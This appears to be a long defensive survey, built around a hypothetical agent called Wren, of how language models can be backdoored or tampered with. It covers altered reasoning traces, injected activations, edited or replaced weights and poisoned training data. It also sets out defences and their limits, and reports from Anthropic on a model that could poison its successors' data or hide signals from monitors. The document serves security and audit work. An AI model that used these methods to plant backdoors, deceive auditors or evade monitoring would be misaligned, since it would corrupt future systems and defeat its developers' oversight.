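Changing a model's reasoning can make many of its answers wrong even if everything else it reads is correct. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested this on four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using questions they had answered correctly. When the researchers replaced the right answer in a model's reasoning with the title of an irrelevant passage, 40% to 64% of the final answers became wrong, although the model still had all the evidence. In 28% to 42% of cases, the model gave the inserted title as its answer. Deleting a step of the reasoning made only 5% to 16% of answers wrong, so most models recovered much better from a missing step than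 from a false conclusion.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can recognise such changes. They used harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, because a model that disowns a confession to fraud may only be rejecting the content. They chose preferences on which the model had given the same answer to seven versions of the question, then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice. When asked afterwards whether all the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and raised no false alarms. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95% of altered reasoning. However, warning models in advance about possible insertions also increased false alarms. For closed models that don't accept edits to their hidden reasoning, the researchers put imitation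 reasoning in the visible answer, so the results may not apply to real hidden reasoning.

Detecting the change and resisting it were largely separate. In 25% of the reasoning tests, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference without identifying the text as foreign. When the insertion was the start of its answer, it identified the text but still followed it in 28% of tests. A developer who records only whether Wren reports inserted text would misjudge both cases.

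Models also rarely report tampering unless asked. In a separate test with 14 models, Wang and colleagues replaced earlier turns in ordinary conversations and asked the models to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on the change unprompted. Some apparent successes depended on accidental clues, such as the hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left behind and Opus 4.5 cited. Opus 4.6 also disowned most of its own successful coding sessions. Models were less likely to detect inserted text that imitated their own responses, so an attacker who has Wren write the false text would probably be harder to catch.

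Wren's developer could adapt the test in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026). Its instructions tell the model that someone may or may not have modified its reasoning, and ask it to solve the problem and answer yes or no on whether tampering occurred. Leaving the reasoning unaltered in half the trials would show how often the model gives false alarms.

Unusually long reasoning may also be a sign of tampering. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that inserting irrelevant neutral text made the reasoning more than three times as long, and inserting a wrong fact made it 45% to 83% longer. Models often recovered after expressing doubt about what they had written. Paraphrasing the reasoning suppressed these doubts and lowered accuracy, which suggests that an attacker could make recovery less likely by changing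 only the style.

### Altered activations

An attacker needs control of the program that runs the model to change activations during a run. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's models would notice such a change. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was about to discuss the word and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern representing the concept. Lindsey then added the pattern to the activations while the model answered a prompt explaining that researchers might inject thoughts.

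A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then identified the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best layer and strength. None of the released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, though a 3% false-alarm rate would still produce that result about one time in 20.

These conditions made detection easier. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. Random patterns had to be much stronger to affect its reports at all, and even then it noticed only 9 in 100. An intruder has no reason to choose a pattern that stands for a single clear concept. Sometimes the model denied any injection while the concept appeared in its answer. For example, it once said that it detected nothing and that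 the ocean remained calm.

An attacker who can change both text and activations may be able to make a forgery look genuine. Lindsey forced a model to answer "bread" to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to. Normally the model said the answer was an accident. When Lindsey added the pattern for bread to the activations before the answer, the model accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the answer had no such effect.

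Developers may learn more by reading a model's activations than by asking the model. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally denied that anyone had injected a concept earlier in its context. Its intermediate layers contained clear signs that it had detected the injection, but these faded in the final layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised reported detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, and false alarms by only 0.6%.

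Training can also improve the reports. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Rivera and Africa trained much smaller models to detect changes to their activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives their best result as 95.5% detection with no false alarms, on concepts absent from their training. It also discusses a simpler explanation for such abilities, that the change makes the input unusual for the model. A detection method can be useful without genuine introspection, but if it responds only to what is unusual, an attacker can try to make the change fit its context, as Lindsey did with the bread.

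Replaying a session on a clean machine avoids these difficulties. The developer feeds the same inputs and random numbers to a signed copy of the weights and compares the probability of each word with the original, allowing for small rounding differences between processors. Replaying every session would roughly double the cost of running Wren. Replaying a random 1% of sessions would have a 99% chance of missing a single altered session, but about a 95% chance of detecting an attack that altered 300.

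### Altering activations to find unknown triggers

Developers can also change activations on purpose. Latent adversarial training is a proposal for making a model safer against inputs that nobody has found yet. At each training step, a search looks for the small change *δ* to the activations that makes the model behave worst. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite that change. In symbols, it chooses the weights to minimise

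average over prompts of [ maximum over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of loss(activations + *δ*) ]

where the loss measures how bad the behaviour is and *ε* limits the size of the change. To apply this to Wren, the developer could define the bad behaviour as issuing a command that contacts an unapproved address. The search would look for activations that produce such a command, and the developer wouldn't need to know which company's name triggers it.

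The argument for the method is that any trigger has to work through the activations. If every trigger shifts the activations at the chosen layer by at most *ε*, and the model behaves well under every shift up to that size, then it behaves well on every trigger, including ones nobody has thought of. Both assumptions can fail, because a trigger may cause a larger shift and the search finds only some of the harmful shifts within the limit. Raising *ε* covers more triggers, but it also trains the model against states that no input could produce, which may make it worse at ordinary tasks.

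Here *δ* stands in for an unknown input, so the method does not cover an intruder on the server. An intruder who can write to the activations can exceed *ε*, make the change in a later layer, or replace the model's answer. A good result in this test is therefore some evidence about hidden triggers but hardly any about a compromised server. The injection experiments have a similar limit, since Lindsey designed them to study introspection, not to measure how well a model resists a real attack.

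### Altered and replaced weights

Weights can change by accident when a fault flips a bit in a server's memory. An attacker who can run a program on the same hardware can sometimes flip bits deliberately by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells. The effect depends on which bit flips. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would probably turn the model's output into nonsense. A checksum of the file on disk detects neither change, because the file itself is unchanged. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flips, and the server can recompute the checksum of the loaded weights at intervals to detect changes.

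Attackers can also edit the weights after training. Banerjee and Aarne say that crude damage is easy to notice because developers save copies of the model throughout training and record its loss, or average prediction error, on test data. A narrow edit may not show up in that record. If it raises the loss by 10 on one prompt in a million, the average rises by only 0.00001, which no one would notice. The sleeper agent that Microsoft described was made with a targeted edit of this kind, which changed fewer than ten neurons.

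Comparing two versions of the weights reveals little during training but works well afterwards. No weight should change between the final audit and release, so a single difference from the signed copy is enough to stop the release.

Replacing the whole model requires write access to the file store or to the system that decides which file a server loads. Wren can't be expected to notice, because the replacement is a different model with only the memories the harness gives it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing the saved copies and verifying their origin at every stage of development. If the developer signed only the final model, an attacker could replace an intermediate copy, and the developer would then sign the model trained from it.

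The signature helps only if the server checks it. An attacker who controls the server can load another model and report that the check succeeded. The developer can test for this from outside by sending fixed prompts and comparing the word probabilities with those from a trusted copy. A replacement trained to imitate Wren would probably still differ by more than rounding error. The test prompts need to look like ordinary requests, because an attacker who recognised them could send them to the real Wren and everything else to the replacement.

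## How to choose defences, and what each can guarantee

A signed checksum protects finished weights from changes, but it doesn't remove any backdoor already in them. Wren's developer has five kinds of defence for keeping backdoors out, finding them or removing them, listed here in the order they act.

| Defence | What it assumes | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Records and access limits | Nobody can both change the data and rewrite the record alone | A file no longer matches its recorded checksum |
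| Filtering | Poison differs from clean text in some way the filter measures | The filter passes test samples that it should remove |
| Voting among models trained on separate data | The attacker changed fewer examples than the vote allows | The vote is close |
| Audit of the finished model | The tester can provoke the behaviour or find traces of it | Often only when someone uses the backdoor |
| Retraining | The new data are clean and affect the planted behaviour | Backdoors that the developer planted as a test survive |

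### Records and access limits

A record of where each document came from helps once somebody finds a poisoned one, because the developer can then look up everything else from the same source and every model trained on it. The record can't show whether a document is poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the address and collection time of each web page, the model that wrote each synthetic example, and every change the company's software made to the data. They also recommend using storage that nobody can overwrite and recalculating checksums regularly. These measures can prove that the training data match the record, but they can't detect poison that was already on a web page when the crawler collected it.

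The record needs far more storage if it has to cover training itself. Banerjee and Aarne consider saving a copy of the model's weights at every training step. For a model with 4 billion parameters at two bytes each, one copy takes 8 gigabytes. Training on 100 billion tokens in steps of a million would produce 100,000 copies, or 800 terabytes, and they would also like to keep the gradients and other data. An auditor could instead rerun a random stretch of training between two saved copies and compare the results if training were exactly repeatable, but it ordinarily isn't.

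If separate teams build separate filters and can't see each other's work, no one on those teams knows enough to write poison that passes every filter. But these access limits slow the work, may produce worse filters, and leave knowledge of the whole pipeline with a few people, who become obvious targets for attackers to recruit.

### Filtering and the odds of random inspection

The simplest filter is a person reading a sample. Suppose Wren's training text contains 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and the developer reads 10,000 at random. Each document has a 0.00025% chance of being poisoned, so the chance of finding at least one is

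1 − (1 − 0.0000025)^10,000 ≈ 2.5%

To reach 95%, the developer would have to read about 1.2 million documents. At a minute each, that would take one person 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of work, and that person would also have to recognise poison on sight. The data monitor that Lamerton and Roger tested could work on a sample of only 100 conversations because, at their lowest poison fraction, such a sample would contain about three poisoned ones. A sample of 100 documents from Wren's web text would contain a poisoned one about 0.025% of the time.

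Software can scan every document, but false alarms then become the problem. A filter that caught all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones would flag a million clean documents, so only one flagged document in 4,000 would be poisoned. The developer could delete all the flagged documents without reading them, but it would lose 1% of its text, which may include material the model needs.

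Banerjee and Aarne calculate that a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned examples forces an attacker to publish a thousand times as many. This assumes that examples get past the filter by chance, so it doesn't apply to the employee, who can test them against the filter first. The Phantom Transfer attack by Draganov and colleagues got past even filters designed with full knowledge of the attack.

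If the filter passes test samples it should catch, someone may have weakened or replaced it, although this check covers only known kinds of poison. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest searching for data that could cause a particular feared behaviour, which should be easier than finding all poison because the list of catastrophic behaviours may be short. For Wren, the developer could search for any text that tells readers to run a program from an unfamiliar address, without needing to know the trigger.

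### Limiting the influence of each example

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a training method whose guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples contain. A hash function, a fixed calculation that turns an example into a number, assigns each training example to one of many parts. The developer trains a separate classifier on each part, and the classifiers vote on every new input. An example's part depends only on its own content, so adding or removing one example changes only one part, and therefore only one classifier and at most one vote on any input.

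Suppose 1,000 classifiers vote 700 to 300 for answer A over answer B. In the worst case, each poisoned example turns a vote for A into a vote for B, which narrows the lead by two:

tolerated changes = (700 − 300) ÷ 2 = 200

After 199 such changes, each adding or removing one example, A still leads by 501 to 499. The 200th produces a tie, so the exact tolerance is 199 or 200, depending on the fixed rule for breaking ties. Editing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, possibly in a different part, so the vote tolerates only about 100 edits. If the attacker can change only the labels and the hash function ignores labels, each edit affects only one vote and the tolerance is again about 200.

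The developer can use this result without having clean data. If the training set contains no more than the tolerated number of changes, training on the original set would have given the same answer. The guarantee is only that the poison didn't change the answer, which may still be wrong.

On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed training images. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs that are harder to classify, the same guarantee held against nine. Harder tasks need more examples per classifier, so the training data can be split into fewer parts. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) estimates the largest usable number of parts by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples needed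 to learn the task. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, this kind of voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided that each classifier learns from as few examples as possible.

Training many classifiers doesn't have to take longer than training one. On 1.28 million small images, Wang and Feizi trained 16 narrow networks in 2.9 hours and one wide network in 5.3 hours, but running the 16 networks took nearly six times as long as running the wide one.

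The scheme works badly for language models. The tolerance can never exceed half the number of parts, so withstanding the roughly 2,750 of the outsider's pages that might get through a standard web filter would take at least 5,500 separately pretrained models. Each would be trained on a tiny share of the text and be much weaker than Wren. There is also no short list of possible answers to vote on, so models that agree in substance may split the vote by wording their answers differently. Voting one word at a time avoids this, but each word depends on the earlier ones, so an attacker who changes an early word also changes what the models vote on next.

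Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, produced the first such guarantees for generated text. They distinguish stability (no word of the output changes) from validity (the attacker can't cause a particular harmful output). In their largest test, they divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to add or remove at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system issue a different valid tool call. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Each answer took 150 seconds on a single processor instead of 0.3, but running the models on many processors at once would remove the delay.

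This guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models started as copies of the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining could corrupt all 500 votes.

In practice, voting can protect against more poison than the proof covers. With 20 parts, the proof can't cover more than ten changed examples. Yet when Ghitu and Wicker corrupted 10% of a preference dataset, the attack's highest success rate across their tests was 48.9% against single models and 5.7% against the vote.

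### A game between attacker and defender

An auditor who receives a finished model has to recognise a backdoor without having controlled the training. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024) study when this is possible, using a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function *f* from an agreed class.
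2. Chance picks an input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *g* from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on the trigger and may disagree on at most a fraction *ε* of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *g* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and must tell which.

The defender can read the whole function and sample more inputs. Guessing wins half the time.

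The attacker must commit to *f* before learning the trigger. Suppose every function in the class returns 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an *f* that returns 1 there and a *g* that returns 1 at another random input. With either function, the defender would see a function that returns 1 at one random input, along with an unrelated random input, so no method could do better than guessing.

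With unlimited computing power, the defender's success depends on the class's VC dimension, *d*. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every combination of answers. Up to a constant factor in the last term, the best chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − *dε*)

To do this, the defender collects the suspect function's answers on at most 1/(5*ε*) random inputs, few enough that they probably include none of the altered ones. It learns from these to predict the answer on the suspect input, repeats the process with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's own answer, the defender reports a backdoor. With *d* = 1,000 and *ε* = one in a million, the constants in the proof give a win rate of about 98.5%. But a neural network's VC dimension grows at least as fast as its number of parameters, so for a model with billions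 of parameters, this result guarantees better than guessing only if *ε* is far below one in a billion.

Real defenders also have limited time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in a class, an efficient defender can use it to win. Defence can even be easier than learning. For small decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, the defender can follow the suspect input down the tree and report a backdoor if the path is unusually long, since random inputs rarely reach the deepest branches. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function computes its answer.

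For general circuits, which can represent any efficient computation of a fixed size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof relies on the cryptographic assumptions that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that efficient obfuscators exist. An obfuscator is a program that rewrites circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two circuits with the same behaviour. The attacker obfuscates a circuit whose answers look random, then obfuscates a second version that differs only on the trigger.

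Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate when subtle cues suggest it is in training and to stop when they are absent. Here *f* is a fully cooperative model, *g* is the deceptive one, and the trigger is an input on which *g* stops cooperating. The analogy does not extend to the game's random trigger, because deceptive behaviour would arise from the model's design and training data, and nothing would require it to work for a trigger chosen at random. They also find defences based on learning unsatisfying here, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception. A mechanistic defence might do better if it could recognise how the model detects that it is in training. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographic obfuscator, but it may produce a model that is hard to interpret in a looser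 sense. Unlike the defender in the game, the developer has the advantage of access to the whole training process.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

The defender in this game at least has a suspect input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that detection can be infeasible without one. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm adds a check for a digital signature, which can be hidden in the last digits of the requested amount. When the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the firm wants. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a bank that can only query the model can't feasibly find an input on which it differs from an honestly trained one. Even seeing some working triggers wouldn't help the bank make new ones.

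Their second construction works even if the bank can read the weights. The firm trains on the right data with the right algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, even with access to the weights, data and random numbers. The proofs cover two simple kinds of model, including networks with one hidden layer, so they don't show that someone could do the same to a large language model.

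The construction does show that a training record would have to include evidence that the random numbers came from a fair source. Without it, a developer that outsources training can't rely on a proof that the firm ran the right algorithm. The developer could supply the numbers, or several servers could generate them jointly, provided that at least one server is honest. Proofs of correct training take the firm considerably more computing than the training itself, and they don't help a developer that relies on the firm to choose the training method.

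### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People wash their hands without checking them for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this comparison for a defence that removes backdoors without detecting them. It builds on an older idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding and subtracting whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, as on a clock, gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Instead of asking it for *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and asks for

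(*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*)

This takes three calls to the program, so the chance of any error is at most 45%. Because that is below half, repeating the calculation with new values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes errors very rare. An attacker who has corrupted the program's answer for one particular *x* and *y* gains almost nothing, because the program is rarely run on that pair.

The method makes no assumptions about who built the model or how. It requires that the model have a certain average accuracy, which the user can measure, and that the true answers follow a suitable pattern, such as a nearly linear or polynomial function of the input. It is only useful if it takes fewer resources than training a new model. The paper gives no equivalent for language, where Wren would need a way to turn a request into several random requests whose answers together determine the answer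 to the original.

### What auditors have found in language models

Auditors can find planted behaviours in language models, some of them quite reliably. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They planted the behaviour in each model using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as investigator, questioning each model and submitting ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

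With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which another model wrote many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The same tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On models trained on example conversations, it helped only modestly, and the improvement largely disappeared with the stronger training against confession. An attacker would presumably choose example conversations and the stronger training.

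Tools that read or alter activations did worse than the best prompting tools. On the easiest models they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but one meant to make the model more honest reduced overall success to 22.3%. Earlier work that Lamerton and Roger cite was more encouraging. It found that a tool for breaking activations into readable features could reveal a hidden objective that direct questions never exposed under realistic conditions. The investigator may explain part of the difference, since it sometimes failed to use good evidence from a tool.

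These rates are weak evidence about a backdoor like Wren's. Several of the behaviours, including flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, whereas Wren's command appears only in one company's folders. The score also allows nine wrong guesses out of ten, so it doesn't measure how often an auditor would flag a clean model.

An auditor testing a model for a secret loyalty to one person can ask about other people as a control. Using five standard techniques with full knowledge of the loyalty, Lamerton and Roger drew loyal answers from a 7-billion-parameter model 18% of the time for the right politician and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. Careless attackers also leave more evidence for an auditor to find. A model trained without examples of when to refuse showed the loyal behaviour towards the wrong politicians in 19% of test conversations, while the carefully trained models almost never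 did.

Defenders can also try to reconstruct the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* considers rules that enter training only through the attacker's choice of which inputs to pair with the bad output. The attacker's training procedure has to learn the rule from those pairs, so nobody can plant a rule this way if it is too hard to learn. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well. In tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker learned a simple rule with a secret key to 86–94% accuracy, and the defender learned it to 85–93%. On a cryptographic rule, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

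The defender still has to get the examples. An existing search tool found good enough examples when the trigger was one or two strings. The defender needed more examples as the number of strings grew, and most runs failed with ten strings. The tool searched for inputs that produced the planted sentence, so the defender already had to know what the backdoor did.

These results don't contradict the theorems, which rule out an efficient method that works against every possible backdoor. The auditors succeeded against some backdoors that ordinary training had produced. The known cryptographic backdoors are inserted in other ways, such as by changing the weights directly or tampering with the random numbers, and no known poisoning attack gives a backdoor the same protection. The theorems are therefore more relevant to a checkpoint from an untrusted publisher, who can insert a backdoor by any route,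 than to web pages published by a stranger. Naming a model's hidden behaviour, recognising a triggered input and reconstructing the trigger are also separate tasks, and success at one doesn't imply success at another.

### Retraining, and an order for Wren

A developer that suspects a backdoor can train the model again. Starting from scratch with clean data and trusted code should remove any backdoor, but takes as much computation as the original training. Further training of the existing model takes less, and Zhan and colleagues found that it removed most of an ordinary backdoor. But a developer can't rely on it against a skilled publisher, because Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that their signature backdoor can survive gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights.

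Forethought asks whether a developer who doesn't know the password for a secret loyalty could remove the loyalty by planting ten other passwords and training the model to ignore them, in the hope that the unknown one stops working too. Another proposal is to plant a master password that overrides the rest and keep it in the model's context after release. Nobody knows whether either works. Wren's developer could get some evidence about the first by planting ten passwords, training against only eight and testing the other two. If those two still work, the attacker's password probably does too. If they have stopped working, that is only weak evidence that the attacker's has as well, because it may work differently.

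Wren's developer should start with approval by several people, storage that nobody can overwrite and records of origin, which Forethought's Plan A also requires. These controls are the main protection against the employee, and they work without anyone having to recognise poison. The developer should then add filters, which mainly protect against the outsider. Voting is worth its running cost only for narrow decisions, such as which of a few tools to call. The developer should audit every release, but a clean audit is not a reason to relax the earlier controls. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest having models from different developers check each other's work, which helps as long as the same attacker hasn't compromised both. Restricting what a running model may do can limit the damage from a backdoor that gets past all of these defences.

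## Which safety proposals cover which kinds of corruption

Wren's developer will probably take its training method from a published paper, model its risk report on another company's and do whatever the law requires, rather than invent its own approach to safety. Each of these leaves some places open to corruption, so the developer needs to know which ones.

The table below uses three grades:

- *modelled*: the document explains how the corruption would work and backs this with a test or a proof;
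- *named*: the document mentions the corruption, or analyses it at length, without a test or proof of its own;
- *absent*: the document does neither.

Measures against the theft of weights don't count, because theft leaves the model unaltered. Feedback includes the rewards an agent observes while it acts.

Three rows are research agendas: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), the list of problems in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). For schemes in which one AI model oversees another, the table includes a critique from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). For company practice, it includes Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) and a later Anthropic report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, both graded on the routes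 to catastrophe they analyse. For the law, it includes Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The last two rows are theoretical work from earlier sections, included for comparison.

| Proposal | Training data | Feedback after release | Memory | Activations and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems* | Absent | Named: flawed and corrupted rewards | Absent | Absent |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2018 | Absent | Named: "Reward corruption" | Absent | Named: "self-modification" |
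| Hendrycks and colleagues | Named: "backdoor" | Named: "poisoned data encountered during deployment" | Absent | Absent |
| *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* | Named: "exploiting the helper" | Named: "trick the human" | Absent | Named: "gradient hacking" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Named: "Poisoning the training data of future models" | Absent | Named: "propagation of complex plans" | Absent |
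| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Named: the same pathway | Absent | Named: spread between sessions | Absent |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Named: "data poisoning" | Named: "feedback loops" | Absent | Named: "model poisoning" |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2017 | Absent | Modelled | Absent | Absent |
| Orseau and Ring, 2011–2012 | Absent | Modelled: the delusion box | Modelled | Modelled: changes to code |

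No agenda, company report or law in the table gets the top grade in any column. The theoretical work gets some top grades, but it deals with idealised agents that Wren barely resembles. The memory column has the most gaps, partly because the three agendas were published before language-model agents kept notes between sessions.

A grade of "absent" means the document doesn't cover a kind of corruption, though someone may still be working on it. Anthropic has redacted part of its description of its training data filters to protect intellectual property. When METR, an evaluation organisation, reviewed one of Anthropic's reports, it asked the company more than two dozen questions and withdrew or softened several objections after getting private answers. The grades cover only what an outsider can check in the public version.

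### What the research agendas ask for

In a 2018 review, Everitt and colleagues compared the agendas of the main AI safety groups and noted which problems each one raised. They found security, meaning robustness to adversaries, in agendas from Berkeley and DeepMind. They listed *Concrete Problems* under flawed rewards, side effects, unsafe exploration and differences between training and use, all of which can arise without an attacker. A developer who followed that agenda could protect Wren from a badly designed reward and still leave it exposed to a bribed rater.

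Their list also includes an adversary that needs no access to the system. Paul Christiano argued that an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations would consider some that contain other intelligent agents. Those agents might have a reason to influence anyone who acts on the resulting predictions. This could corrupt the idealised agent's beliefs even if its data, memory and code were intact. Everitt and colleagues thought it unclear whether this would affect any practical system, and no test of Wren would reveal it.

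Hendrycks and colleagues treat attackers more directly. They illustrate backdoors with a face-recognition system that lets anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery into a building. They also suggest, in a single sentence, research on defending against poisoned data in systems that keep adapting after release. Hillel and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, on user ratings, four years later.

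They also cite a report for the US Department of Defense, which estimates that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. Early decisions are especially important for records of origin. Wren's developer can add an audit or a filter at any time, but it may never be able to find out where a document came from if it didn't record this when the crawler collected it.

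### Oversight schemes that rely on helper models

Several proposals for supervising capable AI use one model to train or check another. FAR.AI calls the supervised model the main system and the other the helper. In learning from human feedback, the helper is the reward model that predicts human ratings. In debate, models argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge answers too hard to check alone. In amplification, a model that imitates people answers a hard question by asking copies of itself easier ones, and a new model learns from the combined answer.

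FAR.AI's researchers argue that all of these are fragile for the same reason. Well-resourced attackers have so far broken every machine learning system that does something non-trivial, so helpers will be vulnerable too. When the helper supplies the training signal, training rewards the main system for whatever the helper scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. Training finds these mistakes by trial and error, without the main system having to plan an attack.

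They rated each scheme on how easily the main system could exploit the helper and how much it would gain by doing so.

| Scheme | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Medium | High | High |
| Debate and similar schemes | Medium | High | High |
| Amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Imitating demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
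| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are subjective, and the best evidence for them comes from Go rather than language models. The researchers had trained an opponent that beat a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Go is a hard case for an attacker because its programs learn by playing opponents who are trying to beat them. In 2023 the researchers gave a 20% chance that someone would solve the problem before AI transforms the world, 45% that someone would solve it afterwards and 35% that nobody ever would.

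Amplification scores high on ability because the model has inside knowledge of its own weaknesses. It scores low on incentive because the model has good reason to avoid asking its copies questions that would make them fail. But one corrupt answer can spread to everything that depends on it. Suppose every question leads to five smaller ones and this continues for four levels. A single hard question then produces 780 smaller ones. If one answer in a thousand is corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that the tree contains at least one is

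1 − 0.999^780 ≈ 54%

Whether that answer changes the final result depends on how the model combines the answers.

The essay treats the main system as the attacker. An outsider can also corrupt the helper directly, possibly with less effort than corrupting the main system would take. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, corrupting the reward model took about a tenth of the poisoned data needed to corrupt the assistant. That gap would offer no protection if the helper judged or filtered without training anything. Debate has a similar weakness if both debaters were trained from the same pretrained model, since neither is likely to expose a trigger that affects both.

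FAR.AI's researchers considered both making helpers harder to exploit and designing schemes that still work when a helper fails. They preferred the second approach because few people were working on it. Wren's developer could apply it on a small scale by training several reward models on ratings from separate groups of people and having staff read the answers on which the models disagree.

The grades in the coverage table apply to this critique, not to the schemes it criticizes. A developer who adopts debate is not protected just because someone else has described its weakness.

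### A model that poisons its successors

Anthropic's risk reports contain the most detailed company analysis in the table. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models was very low but not fully negligible. The February 2026 report covers eight pathways by which such actions could lead to catastrophe, and the Mythos Preview report covers six. Both include a pathway in which a model helping to write or edit training data gives a later model goals chosen by the first model.

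Anthropic explains in its February report why it would be difficult for a model to poison its successor's training data. The model has to insert enough poison to change its successor's motives, keep each example subtle enough to leave no clear evidence, and keep the total amount of suspicious-looking data small. If the examples are subtler, the model probably needs more of them. It would also have to misbehave in many separate sessions, because one session can't produce enough data. A model that turned malicious only once, in some odd situation, could not complete the attack without other forms of sabotage.

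Anthropic rated each reason for thinking the risk low, and gave two of them lower ratings when it assessed Mythos Preview.

| Reason for thinking the risk low | Claude Opus 4.6, February | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| The model seems unlikely to try | Strong | Moderate |
| Staff and software review the data | Moderate | Weak |
| Later audits will be better | Weak | Weak |

The review consists of automatic filters on much of the training data, but not all of it, and regular spot checks by people. In the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic identifies two gaps: it usually applies less strict review to the data that train its monitoring models, and a model could tamper with a small part of a dataset after the filters have run. A future monitor, which is a helper in FAR.AI's sense, is meant to catch other problems, but poisoning it takes far less tampering than changing a successor's goals in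 general.

Anthropic also describes how a model could poison data with code that looks innocent. The model would hide a signal in the prompts that ask for synthetic training examples, and another copy of the model would recognise the signal and write poisoned answers. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview might be unable to do this without revealing the plan in its written reasoning, which other models monitor.

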